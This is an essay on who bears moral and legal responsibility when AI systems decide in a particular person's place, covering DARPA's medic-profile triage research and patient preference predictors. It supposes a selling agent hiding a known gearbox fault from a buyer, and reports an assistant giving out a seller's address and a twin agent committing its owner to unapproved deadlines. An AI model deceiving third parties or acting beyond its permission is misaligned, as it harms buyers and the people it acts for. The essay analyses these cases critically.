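# Who is responsible when an AI system decides in place of a particular person

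## What it means to stand in for a particular person

A stand-in system is an AI system built or set to decide as one particular person would. Most AI tools are designed to give a good answer, but a stand-in system is designed to give that person's answer, which may be worse. Researchers have built or proposed triage systems that rank casualties by a chosen medic's priorities and algorithms that predict which treatment an unconscious patient would have wanted, and companies market personal agents that write and bargain in their owner's name. Moral philosophers and lawyers have long-standing views about who is responsible when one human acts for another and somebody gets hurt. Those views are hard to apply when a machine acts instead and the person whose judgment it reproduces did not know about the decision.

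Three cases, all invented, give the question some shape.

In the medic case, an army medical service sets up a triage system to follow the priorities of an experienced medic, who has agreed to this and is elsewhere on the day. A soldier from the medic's own unit and a stranger with worse injuries reach a post that can treat only one person at a time. The system puts the soldier first, as the medic would have done. The junior medic on duty follows the ranking, and the stranger dies.

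In the patient case, a hospital has a model trained on a patient's messages and on interviews the patient gave for this purpose while well. Later the patient develops severe pneumonia and cannot speak. The model predicts that the patient would refuse a ventilator. The patient's daughter, who now makes the medical decisions, agrees with the prediction. The doctors withhold ventilation, and the patient dies.

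In the seller case, a car owner asks a personal agent, trained on the owner's past emails, to sell the car. The emails clearly show that the gearbox is failing. They also show that the owner usually doesn't mention such faults when selling. The agent leaves the gearbox out of the listing and sells the car, and a month later the buyer pays for a new gearbox.

### Proxies and assistants

In *A Proxy Culture* (2015), the philosopher Luciano Floridi says that P is a proxy for R if and only if P stands for R and can also stand in for R. To stand for someone is to refer to them, as a name or a photograph does, and to stand in for someone is to act in their place. A photograph of the medic stands for the medic but can't stand in for them, and Floridi calls such things signs. Chicory coffee stands in for coffee, because people drink it instead, but it doesn't refer to coffee. Floridi calls such things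 surrogates. In medical ethics, though, a surrogate is a human who decides for a patient who lacks capacity, like the daughter in the patient case, and that meaning is more useful here.

Sweeney (2023), in *Avatars as Proxies*, applies the definition to AI systems that represent people, and adds that the relation can fade over time. Suppose Bill sends John to council meetings as his proxy. John always votes as Bill would, but over the months the other members come to treat him as acting for himself. He then no longer stands for Bill, and Sweeney thinks the grounds for holding Bill responsible can disappear at the same time. The same could happen in the medic case. If the staff at the post think of the ranking as that medic's ranking, the system is a proxy. If a year later everyone calls it "the triage software" and nobody remembers whose priorities it follows, it is no longer a proxy, even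 though its code hasn't changed. But it would be odd if the medic's responsibility depended entirely on what the staff remember. Their forgetting may well change what they can fairly demand of the medic, but it can't change whether the medic's priorities helped to put the stranger second.

The patient case less clearly meets the other condition, since the model only makes a prediction and humans make the decision. For systems of this kind, *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) separates authority from influence. A low-authority system can only make suggestions, while a high-authority one can spend money or commit the person to a decision. But a clinical model with no authority can still steer a patient's care if the clinicians act on its forecasts. So whether the model stands in for the patient depends on how the daughter used its prediction. The model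 decided in the patient's place if she deferred to it, but it was close to a sign if she already knew her parent's mind and took the prediction as one more piece of evidence.

A stand-in for a particular person and a general assistant are held to different standards of error. Bonagiri and colleagues contrast a travel assistant that books a flight with an AI self that writes in a woman's style, reasons from her documents and signs messages in her name. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of workplace AI, distinguishes professional competence, which concerns how good the work is, from personal fidelity, which concerns whose judgment the system represents. When the agent in the seller case hid a failing gearbox, its work was dishonest, as an assistant's would have been, but it made no mistake as a copy of the seller.

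Real systems often fall somewhere in between. In *Project Deal*, the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude buy and sell for employees in a one-week marketplace at its San Francisco office. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* (2026) reports that 69 employees took part, each with a $100 budget, and that Claude first interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy, their target prices and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. An agent briefed this way carries out wishes its owner has stated, whereas the agent in the seller case reproduces a habit its owner never stated and might deny having.

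Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *From Role to Person*, describe "twin agents" that convey an absent colleague's knowledge and perspective to the rest of the office. They say such an agent should never impersonate the colleague or commit to actions on the colleague's behalf. Under that rule, the seller's agent could tell a buyer what the owner would probably say about the car but could not sell it.

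### The people involved

Six roles are involved whenever a stand-in system does harm. The person copied is the one whose values, habits or priorities the system reproduces. The principal is the person or body that authorises another to act for it. The acting human receives the output and acts on it or lets it stand. The maker designs and trains the system, and the deploying institution puts it to use. The sixth role is the person harmed.

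| Role | Medic case | Patient case | Seller case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person copied | The experienced medic | The patient | The owner |
| Principal | The army medical service | The patient | The owner |
| Acting human | The junior medic on duty | The daughter and the doctors | Nobody, unless the owner reads the listing first |
| Maker | The system's developer | The model's developer | The company behind the agent |
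| Deploying institution | The army medical service | The hospital | None |
| Person harmed | The stranger | The patient | The buyer |

One person can hold several of these roles. The car owner is both the person copied and the principal, so the owner is responsible both under a theory that blames whoever delegated the task and under one that blames whoever supplied the judgment. The two theories lead to different conclusions in the medic case, because the medic supplied the priorities, but the medical service authorised the system and uses it for its own work.

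In the patient case, unlike the other two, the person harmed is the person copied. The stranger and the buyer are third parties who never agreed to live with the medic's loyalties or the owner's sales habits, and an accurate copy does not make the harm to them any less. For the patient, accuracy comes close to settling whether there was a harm at all. A patient who would have refused the ventilator died in the way they preferred, while one who would have accepted it died because of a wrong guess.

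### What "responsible" means

Someone is causally responsible for a death if they helped bring it about. Moral responsibility requires more. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a person flips a switch and causes an explosion they had no reason to expect, but it is doubtful that anyone should blame them. Legal responsibility depends on what a court will make someone pay or suffer for, and it does not always require personal fault. For example, under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, which Sweeney mentions, an employer answers for what employees do in the course of their work.

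Philosophers also distinguish three kinds of moral responsibility. An act is attributable to a person when it expresses that person's values or character. A person is answerable for an act when others can fairly ask them to justify it, and accountable when others can fairly blame them, punish them or make them repair the harm.

Susan Wolf's story of JoJo is the standard example of how an action can be attributable to someone who may not be accountable for it. JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, grows up to be a sadistic dictator himself and is glad of it. His cruelty is plainly attributable to him because it comes from values he endorses. Wolf doubts that it is fair to blame him, since his upbringing left him unable to see what is wrong with those values. Gary Watson replied that attributing the cruelty to JoJo is already a serious moral judgment, and that accountability is a further matter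 with its own conditions, including fairness.

David Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that a full theory of responsibility needs all three conceptions. He gives the example of a mother who can't stop caring for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Shoemaker thinks her love reflects on who she is, but that asking her to justify it would be pointless, so the love is attributable to her but she isn't answerable for it. Smith (2012), in a reply also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, disagrees. Smith argues that the love does rest on reasons, namely a shared history, since a mother who had given the boy up at birth would feel no such love. For Smith, answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Someone is responsible for a thing if it would make sense, in principle, to demand that they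 justify it, which is why nobody is responsible for their height. Accountability, on this view, is answerability in cases where someone has broken a specific obligation to others. Smith admits to seeing no way to settle the disagreement over examples like the mother rationally.

The analysis of the three cases does not depend on who wins that dispute, because even a defender of Smith's view has to say exactly what each person should justify. The experienced medic's priority is their own, whatever one concludes about the death, and it makes good sense to ask, "Why do you put your own unit first?" It makes much less sense to ask the medic why this stranger had to wait, because the medic never saw the stranger and made no decision that day.

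Someone who has a part in a harm is to blame for it only if two conditions are met, and one of them is control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) finds that most accounts require some causal influence over the outcome and some freedom to act without compulsion. In an influential version by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, control depends on whether the action came from a process that is the person's own and that responds to reasons. The owner in the seller case seems to fail that test for the listing, since a trained model produced it while the owner was doing something else. But the owner did control the earlier choice to hand over the emails and let the agent sell.

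That earlier choice may be enough to make the person responsible. Carolina Sartorio's principle of derivative responsibility holds that someone who is responsible for X is also responsible for Y if X causes Y and they meet the relevant knowledge conditions. Any argument for holding the copied person responsible will probably need a step like this, since that person is usually absent when the harm occurs.

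The argument then depends on the other condition, knowledge, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes as the cognitive state a person must be in to be responsible for something. On a common view, an owner who never considered that the agent might pick up the habit of silence is not excused if they could and should have realised it would. But Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman argue that ignorance is blameworthy only if it goes back to some earlier act that the person knew to be wrong. An owner who never thought about the matter has committed no such act, so on this view a great deal of everyday carelessness with stand-in systems would not be blameworthy.

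Both conditions get harder to meet as more people contribute, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The encyclopedia's entry on computing gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, weak testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up on accident reports all played a part, though perhaps none would have been fatal alone. If someone seems to deserve blame for a harm but no one meets the conditions for it, there is a responsibility gap.

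### Four ways the harm can arise

The simplest possibility is that the copy was inaccurate. Perhaps the patient would have accepted the ventilator, and the model gave too much weight to some bleak jokes in old messages. A good test score does not rule this out, because a system can predict what people will do and still misunderstand why. Bonagiri and colleagues describe one that correctly predicts which patients will miss appointments but labels them poorly motivated, when the real cause is unreliable transport. A copy can also go wrong in new situations. Sweeney imagines a proxy with strict instructions to vote for a candidate who is found to be a fraud just before the vote. The instructions don't cover that, so the proxy has to guess. When the copy is inaccurate, suspicion falls first on those who built it and those who relied on it without checking.

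A copy can also be accurate when the person's own judgment is bad, as in the medic and seller cases. Better engineering would only have reproduced the medic's partiality more reliably, so it would not have saved the stranger. In such cases, the person copied may be responsible, and so may whoever decided that their judgment was worth copying.

Sometimes the system acts outside its remit. In another of Sweeney's examples, John goes to the council meeting to vote in Bill's place and picks a fight. His vote counts as Bill's act, but the fight does not. The limits are seldom so clear for software. Bonagiri and colleagues point to agents that stay within a broad category of permission but go beyond what the person would have endorsed, such as a designer's digital twin that commits her to deadlines she would have questioned. Something similar may have happened on Facebook Marketplace. Kinchlow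 (2026) reported in *Meta AI Shares Seller's Address* that Meta's Muse AI gave out a seller's pickup address and arranged a deal, and that a buyer turned up at the seller's home unexpectedly. Muse was working as an assistant, so only permission was at issue, not fidelity. An agent can also predict a person's wishes correctly and still lack permission to act on them. The car owner might have been glad to include a set of winter tyres to close the sale, and the agent might have predicted this without having permission to give them away.

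Finally, the system may have chosen well and been unlucky. In an altered version of the medic case, the ranking puts the badly hurt stranger first, as any good medic would, and the soldier, who looked stable, dies of internal bleeding that no one could have detected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) says that moral luck occurs when someone can be correctly judged for something that depends significantly on factors beyond their control. Many people reject the idea because they think we can be judged only for what is in our control. Their opponents point to cases such as two assassins with identical intentions, one of whom misses because a bird deflects the bullet. Only the other is a murderer, and that looks like a moral difference. But both assassins set out to kill, whereas the system's choice was sound when it was made, so there is no wrongful act for the bad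 luck to make worse.

It is often hard to tell from outside which of the four has happened. Andersson and Elmqvist describe a worker who doubts something a colleague's twin agent has said. The worker can't tell whether the agent has a poor model of the colleague, the underlying language model has malfunctioned, or the colleague really thinks that and the worker never knew. *Work Agents* recommends testing such systems on held-out cases, which the person also decides from comparable information. These tests show how often the copy agrees with the person, but not whether it did so in the decision that caused the harm. The patient can't be asked what they would have decided. The experienced medic can be, but a medic who has just heard about the stranger's death has a strong reason to deny that they would have made the same decision.

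The parties also have reasons to describe the same event differently. Bonagiri and colleagues expect a platform to deny responsibility by saying that its model personalised itself to the user's data, while others blame the user because the twin acted as her. In the seller case, the owner will say that the agent misrepresented them, and the company will say that the agent learned from the owner's emails. Those emails could probably settle the matter, but the buyer doesn't have them.

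## Triage systems that decide as a chosen medic would

Of the three cases, the medic case is the closest to something researchers have already built. In 2022 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, launched a programme called In the Moment to develop software that could make triage decisions without a human checking each one. DARPA's call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), begins with the difficulty of testing such software. Engineers normally test an AI system by comparing its answers with the right ones, but two good medics can look at the same casualties and disagree about who should go first, leaving no agreed answer to compare with. DARPA proposed measuring instead how closely the software decides like a human whom people already trust.

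### From a medic's answers to a score

The programme starts by picking out difficult decisions, which DARPA defines as those where trusted decision-makers often disagree, no right answer exists, and time and resources are short. Choosing which of two bleeding people to treat first might qualify, but stopping a bleed wouldn't, because it is mostly a matter of skill. DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions*, written for a related research competition, describes a key decision-making attribute as something other than competence and expertise that shapes an expert's decisions. A medic's profile therefore records how they tend to decide when medical knowledge doesn't settle the matter, and leaves out most of what makes them a good medic.

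Researchers measure those leanings with short scenario questions called probes. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) describe a set they developed for the programme in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*. One attribute they measure, volume of life, is the weight a medic gives to saving as many people as possible. A typical probe describes two casualties and offers five courses of action. Medics who score high on this attribute tend to favour casualties likely to survive, while low scorers go to whoever is worst hurt.

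Few people answer such questions the same way every time, so Cohn and colleagues record the spread of a medic's answers as well as the average. Suppose two medics have the same average, but one gives middling answers to every question and the other swings between the extremes. A system set to that average would be a poor copy of the second medic.

Measuring a spread takes many answers. The team estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 probes per person in each scenario, but they used fewer and filled the gaps with statistical smoothing. One study had about 12 probes per attribute, which they later judged too few. A newer version of the method compares each medic's answers with patterns in a larger group, so part of each medic's profile now comes from what other people did.

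Developers then set a language model to the profile and give it the same probes. To compare the medic's spread of answers, P, with the system's, Q, Cohn and colleagues use a quantity called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It takes the average of the two spreads, M, and measures how far each of them lies from that average:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another. It is zero when the medic and the system give the same mix of answers and largest when the two mixes don't overlap, so low divergence means high alignment.

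This score compares overall patterns rather than individual decisions, so a high alignment score is only limited evidence that a system decides as the medic would. Suppose a medic puts their own unit first in half of all cases, those where the injuries are similar. A system that did so only in the other half would produce the same mix of answers, but its decision would differ from the medic's in every case.

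The last step is to ask medics whether they would delegate. DARPA defines trust as a person's willingness to hand over a difficult decision. In its proposed test, triage professionals see the answers of several decision-makers, without knowing which are software, and say which decision-maker they prefer. DARPA wanted them to prefer an aligned system to a baseline, meaning a similar system with no profile, 60% of the time by the end of the first phase and 85% by the end of the second.

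### Four attributes at one crash

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested four attributes in the later phase of the programme. An invented crash shows how each one works. An army truck has rolled over and is leaking fuel. The driver, from the medic's own unit, caused the crash by speeding. The passenger, from another unit, did nothing wrong and is somewhat worse hurt. A third soldier is missing.

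| Attribute | How far the medic... | What a high score favours at the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Merit focus | prioritises patients by their moral responsibility for the situation | Treating the passenger first, since the driver caused the crash |
| Affiliation focus | prioritises patients by their connection to the medic's own unit | Treating the driver first |
| Personal safety | prioritises their own safety when there is danger | Staying back until the fuel is no longer a threat |
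| Search or stay | prioritises looking for more patients over treating the ones already found | Going to look for the missing soldier |

A medic with a strong affiliation focus and a weak merit focus would probably treat the driver first. If the affiliation focus were also weak, the medic would instead start with the passenger, whose injuries are worse.

### Setting a model to a profile

The simplest way to give a language model a profile is to write it into the model's instructions. Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) did this in *ALIGN* with an attribute called moral desert, which closely resembles merit focus. They work at Kitware, a software company that built some of the programme's systems. For the high setting, they instruct the model to favour patients who have shown moral merit, such as people hurt while helping others, and allow it to withhold resources from people hurt through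 wrongdoing or their own neglect. For the low setting, they instruct it to decide by medical urgency or other factors unrelated to the patient's conduct.

In their example, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief is more seriously injured. With ordinary instructions, the model selects the thief for treatment first and cites the injuries. With moral desert set high, the same model selects the other person first, citing that person's greater "moral merit".

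The developers wrote those instructions without taking anything from a particular medic, and the model's training determines how it interprets them. Real medics' judgments are more specific. A medic might put thieves last but not feel that way about a soldier who forgot to wear a helmet, and the reference to neglect covers the soldier too. So even if the medic's views are measured accurately, the developers and the model supply much of the judgment, and it would be a stretch to attribute the whole decision to the medic.

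Ravichandran and colleagues also measured how often the instructions worked. They used a dataset of 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, from *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* by Hu, Ray and colleagues. For each attribute the target was either high or low. Models without a profile scored almost exactly 50%, because a model that makes the same choice for both targets will match one and miss the other. With the instructions, the averages for four models ranged from about 66% to 75%, so even the best missed roughly one choice in four. These were fairly small models, and newer ones may well do better. But the test was also easier than copying a person, because it used one attribute at a time and set it to an extreme.

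In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) use a language model to score the options and a formula to make the final choice. The model is given five similar examples and then scores each option on each attribute, from 0 to 1. The formula picks the option whose scores are closest to the target profile. Their published tests used general moral questions and ratings of chatbot answers, but Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes the same design for triage.

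Suppose that, for the crash, the model scores "treat the driver first" 0.1 on merit focus and 0.9 on affiliation focus, and scores "treat the passenger first" 0.9 and 0.1. The medic's profile is 0.3 for merit and 0.8 for affiliation. The distance from the profile to the driver option is √(0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.22. The distance to the passenger option is √(0.6² + 0.7²), or about 0.92, so the system chooses the driver. If the medic's affiliation focus were 0.2 instead, the distances would be about 0.73 and 0.61, and the system would choose the passenger.

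The passenger's worse injuries do not affect this simplified sum. They would matter only if they changed the model's scores or if somebody added medical urgency as an attribute.

With this design, an investigator could check the stored numbers after something goes wrong to see whether the driver went first because of the medic's profile or because the model scored the options strangely. That would help to show whether the system copied the medic inaccurately or accurately copied the medic's bad judgment. In an interview with Proto (2022), the law professor Sara Gerke said that models for decisions like trauma triage should be interpretable, since one person may have to die so that another can live.

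### What the experiments found

The programme's early results were mixed. Cohn and colleagues showed decisions by unnamed systems to 32 people, including military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics, and found that alignment did not significantly predict trust. They then made the scenarios clearer and ran another study. This time alignment predicted trust for volume of life, but not reliably for quality of life, which is the weight a medic gives to how well survivors will function. When the team changed how they measured both attributes and recalculated the scores from that same study, alignment predicted trust for both. It's reasonable to improve a poor measure, but a positive result that appears only after such a change is weaker evidence.

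McVay and colleagues' result is worth more because it comes from new participants. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and report results for 64. McVay leads the programme's separate evaluation team, though two of the co-authors work for Kitware. The researchers measured each participant's attributes, then showed the participant decisions from a system aligned with those attributes, a misaligned system and a baseline, and asked how much they trusted each. Participants gave higher trust ratings to systems that decided more as they did, with a correlation of .22 when the systems varied on a single attribute and .23 when they varied on several.

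Squaring the correlation of 0.22 between alignment and trust gives 0.048, so alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust. The rest comes from other factors, which could include how trusting a participant is in general and whether the decisions seemed medically sound. DARPA's original targets for the link were 0.3 and then 0.5. Those targets refer to a slightly different statistic, so the comparison is rough, but 0.22 is clearly below both.

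The delegation result looks much stronger. When participants had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time, which matches DARPA's target for the second phase. A one-unit rise in the alignment measure was associated with 2.75 times the odds of choosing the aligned system.

These two findings are compatible. Suppose trusting medics rate every system about 4 out of 5, wary medics rate every system about 2, and each medic gives the aligned system an extra tenth of a point. Alignment would then explain almost none of the variation in ratings, yet every medic would choose the aligned system. The 85% figure shows which system most people prefer, but gives little indication of how strongly they prefer it. A forced choice also has no option for a medic who would not hand real casualties to either system.

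People's preference between two systems doesn't show how well they would oversee either one. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) distinguishes the delegation people intend from the delegation they enact, which includes what they check and when they take back control. Someone who delegates a lot but catches mistakes quickly may be a better overseer than someone who delegates little and checks nothing.

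There is also some evidence that the attributes reflect how people act as well as how they answer questionnaires. McVay and colleagues report that people's measured attributes predicted their behaviour in a more open virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated patients and whom they evacuated, but don't say how strong these effects were.

In October 2025 the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) used DARPA's methods in trials at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, the trials covered merit focus, affiliation focus, and how much medics care about the quality and quantity of life. Researchers measured participants' priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. Participants also reviewed the responses of a "medic" whose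 priorities did or did not match theirs, and decided whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI system. Dstl's account includes no results, and none appear to have come out since.

Hiding the AI is sensible because it stops people's general feelings about AI from distorting the comparison. Cohn and colleagues did the same. But a participant who agrees to delegate may think the decision would go to a colleague, and might have asked different questions about a machine. Such trials are therefore stronger evidence about whose decisions medics like than about whether medics would knowingly leave a life-or-death choice to software.

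### Willingness and justification

Matt Turek, who managed the programme in its first years, goes further in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* (2024) and presents the alignment score as a way of establishing "appropriate trust". The experiments don't support that claim. They show that people are somewhat more willing to delegate to a system that decides as they do, which would also be true of people with terrible priorities. A medic who would leave a dying stranger to treat a friend's broken wrist would probably trust a system that does the same. A fairer system would have a low alignment score with this medic. Some participants may therefore have turned down the better system, and the experiments don't rule this out.

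A defender of the programme could reply that it deals only with decisions that have no right answer. If two rankings are equally defensible, the medic isn't turning down a better system, so it makes sense to prefer the ranking they could explain as their own. That seems right for equally defensible rankings, but disagreement among experts doesn't show that every expert's answer is defensible. In the thief example, one choice is based on the injuries and the other on a view about who deserves help, and it is at least doubtful that a medic may act on such a view.

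The argument also depends heavily on the word "trusted". DARPA assumes that people already trust the medics it uses as models to make such decisions. The medics presumably earned that trust mostly through competence, shown by their training and good record. The profile deliberately leaves out competence, so a system set to an excellent medic's profile will have the medic's leanings but may not have comparable skill, which the alignment score doesn't measure.

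Cohn and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They warn that copying individuals can amplify their biases, for instance when a strong concern for quality of life gives severely disabled patients lower priority. They recommend that standard medical doctrine limit any personal profile. This is good advice, but it means that much of the justification for a decision would come from the doctrine.

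### Whose priorities the system follows

DARPA's call describes two possible uses. In one, the senior surgeon who commands a combat hospital tunes a system to their own priorities. In the other, soldiers with little medical training use a system modelled on a group of experienced decision-makers, whose decisions become the standard for the entire force.

The experiments fit the hospital example much better than the small-unit one, because participants judged each system by how well it matched their own priorities, as the surgeon would. The soldiers in the small unit would be using a system that follows someone else's priorities, as would the junior medic and the practitioners whom Dstl hopes to guide with an experienced medic's principles. A junior medic whose priorities differ from the experienced medic's is in the same position as a participant judging the misaligned system. If McVay and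 colleagues are right, that junior medic will trust the ranking less because it reflects the experienced medic's priorities.

Some attributes also change meaning when they move from one person to another. A brave medic may score very low on personal safety and be willing to run to the leaking truck, but if a junior medic follows a system with that profile, the junior medic is the one who might be burned. Affiliation focus has a similar problem because it concerns loyalty to the medic's "own" unit. If a profile records only the strength of this loyalty, somebody still has to decide whether the system should favour the experienced medic's comrades or those of whoever is using it, and the experienced medic may never hear about that decision.

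Copying a group doesn't avoid the problem. DARPA expected its evaluations to use perhaps three to five trusted decision-makers, who would not have to agree. In the first phase, the systems had to match the largest cluster of human profiles. A medic outside that cluster would have little effect on the result, however good their reasons. *From Talk to Triage*, a perspective paper that uses medical triage as an example, argues that designers must ask whom and which values they are aligning a system with, and that the answer should vary with the context. Even then, whoever picks the profile for a given context makes a moral choice.

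DARPA planned for ethical advice, which *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) assigns to a University of Maryland research laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation. Researchers from both took part in a DARPA podcast episode, *When should machines decide?* (2024). The ICMM Center of Reference's *LILI.2024 Program* (2024), for a workshop on military medicine and AI, lists a talk by Daniel Trusilo on the ethical, legal and societal implications of In the Moment. Crootof (2024), a law professor and DARPA's first visiting scholar on ethical, legal and societal implications, discusses accountability for military AI more generally in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*. But none of the programme's ethics advisers appears to have published an account of who is responsible when a system follows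 a medic's profile and somebody dies.

In one of its two examples, the call says that the hospital commander would likely be held responsible for decisions made in the hospital, including those of any autonomous system. It cites the commander's position, authority and training. None of these depends on the system being a copy of the commander, so the commander would presumably be just as responsible if the system followed somebody else's priorities.

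The small-unit example does not name anyone. The people whose decisions the system copies are elsewhere, and the soldier using it may not know enough medicine to question it. Turek expected the research to lead both to systems that a human can override and to fully automatic ones. The second phase began in April 2025 and adds cybersecurity to triage. Kitware describes its aim as delegation with the human "off the loop". In a fully automatic version of the medic case, the junior medic would not decide who goes first.

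## Systems that predict what an incapacitated patient would choose

In the patient case, unlike the medic case, nobody can ask the person the system copies what they would have decided. Doctors faced this problem long before there was software for it, and they have a fairly settled order of steps for handling it.

*AI help in predicting the patient's will?* (Technical University of Munich, 2025) describes how treatment is usually decided for an incapacitated patient. If the patient left a living will, a kind of advance directive that states which treatments they would accept, the doctors follow it. If there isn't one, relatives or legal representatives work out what the patient would presumably have wanted. When an emergency leaves no time for that, the doctors do what is in the patient's best interests.

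The middle step is substituted judgment, which requires the surrogate to decide as the patient would have. This can conflict with best interests. The daughter in the patient case may think a ventilator would do her parent good but be sure that her parent would refuse it, and under substituted judgment she should then refuse it. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend the common view that this standard respects the patient's former autonomy, because it ties the decision to values the patient held when last able to decide. They add that in many of these cases no option is medically superior, so the right choice depends largely on how the patient would have weighed, say, a longer life against a more comfortable one.

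Under Singapore law, doctors deciding about resuscitation should consider the patient's best interests but don't have to follow the patient's care plan or appointed proxy, according to *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025).

### How well surrogates do

Advance directives would settle many cases if people wrote them and doctors could find them, but decades of campaigns to promote them have had limited success. Earp and colleagues cite a review by Morrison and colleagues that found no evidence that advance care planning influences decisions at the end of life or makes care more likely to match the patient's goals. So the decision often falls to the family. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman who has spent almost a week on a ventilator and whose kidneys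 are failing. Her children must soon decide about dialysis, and perhaps a feeding tube, while trying to remember anything she ever said on the subject.

Surrogates often misremember or wrongly guess what a patient would want. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) summarises a widely cited 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues, in which surrogates responding to hypothetical scenarios got the patient's wishes wrong about 32% of the time. They frequently projected their own preferences onto the patient. Newer work suggests that this habit persists. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports a study in which surrogates' own values seemed to contribute to their recommendations for patients with dementia.

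Surrogates predict patients' wishes correctly 68% of the time on average, and their accuracy varies widely with the question. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) misreads this average as a ceiling that surrogates rarely exceed. Meier and colleagues analysed a Swiss survey of people over 50 in which both members of a couple answered questions about their own wishes and each other's. When asked whether their partner would want life-prolonging treatment with little hope of regaining capacity, 81.3% answered correctly. Errors were far more common on some broader questions, such as where the partner would like to die. Just over 80% of respondents thought they knew their partner's treatment wishes "rather" or "very" well. Confident respondents did better, but not by enough to justify their confidence.

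The evidence that Meier and colleagues review is mixed on whether a frank conversation beforehand helps surrogates predict what a patient would choose. Some of it suggests that such conversations mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

David Wendler, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, told the journalist Kusterbeck that many surrogates also find having to decide distressing and burdensome. Those who stop treatment can feel responsible for the death, and those who continue it feel bad about what they put the patient through. Relieving this distress is part of the case for predictive software, separate from any gain in accuracy.

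### From population data to a copy of the patient

Wendler and Annette Rid proposed the patient preference predictor, or P3. Researchers would ask a large number of people which treatments they would want in various hypothetical situations, then look for correlations between their answers and their age, sex and other demographic details. Suppose that most women over 80 in the survey would refuse a ventilator for severe pneumonia. If an 82-year-old woman arrives with severe pneumonia and can't speak, the P3 predicts from her demographic details alone that she would refuse too.

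Critics objected that this is the wrong kind of evidence, even if the predictions are good, because the woman's age isn't her reason for refusing anything. In response, Earp and colleagues' *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) proposed the personalised version, or P4. Developers would fine-tune a large language model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data so that its output shifts towards the patterns in that data. The data would come from the patient or describe them: emails, blog posts, health records, questionnaires, interviews. A clinician would then describe the medical situation and ask the model what this patient would choose.

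Much of the personal writing used to train such a system has little to do with medicine, and people curate what they post. Earp and colleagues reply that people also present a polished version of themselves in formal care planning, for instance by playing up family values, and that developers can leave social media out. Trivial changes in the wording of a question can also change a language model's answer. A fine-tuned model may fall back on the most common views in its original training data, and the family would then mistake a general opinion about ventilators for the patient's own. Earp and colleagues expect better training and testing to deal with both problems. They may be right, but they had not yet finished a detailed prototype of their system when they wrote.

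Dilemma training, or P4-DT, avoids relying on messy old messages. While still well, a person answers invented treatment dilemmas, and the system uses those answers to predict the person's choice in a new one. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, from the National University of Singapore, describes a system of this sort. It tracks how a person's priorities, such as longevity, comfort, independence and the burden on others, shift between contexts. It also shows which values led to each recommendation, so the person can object while they still have the capacity to do so.

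| | Data | How it produces a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| P3 | Survey answers and demographic details from many people | Finds what people like the patient tend to choose |
| P4 | The patient's own writings, records and interviews | Fine-tunes a language model on them, then asks it about the case |
| P4-DT | The patient's answers to invented dilemmas | Applies the priorities in those answers to a new dilemma |

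Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) note in *Patient preference predictors revisited* that no preference predictor had reached clinical practice 18 years after the first was proposed. They attribute this more to the predictors' design than to problems with ethics or accuracy. Developers have treated the predictor as a high-tech advance directive that gives a few general preferences, regardless of the setting or how fast the patient's condition is changing.

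### What 70.6% means

The working predictors in the best-known test are closer to a P3 than to a P4. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) used answers from 1,811 people in the Swiss survey that Meier and colleagues also analysed. They trained three models to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information likely to be in a health record, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the respondents' own partners, and accuracy reached 70.6%.

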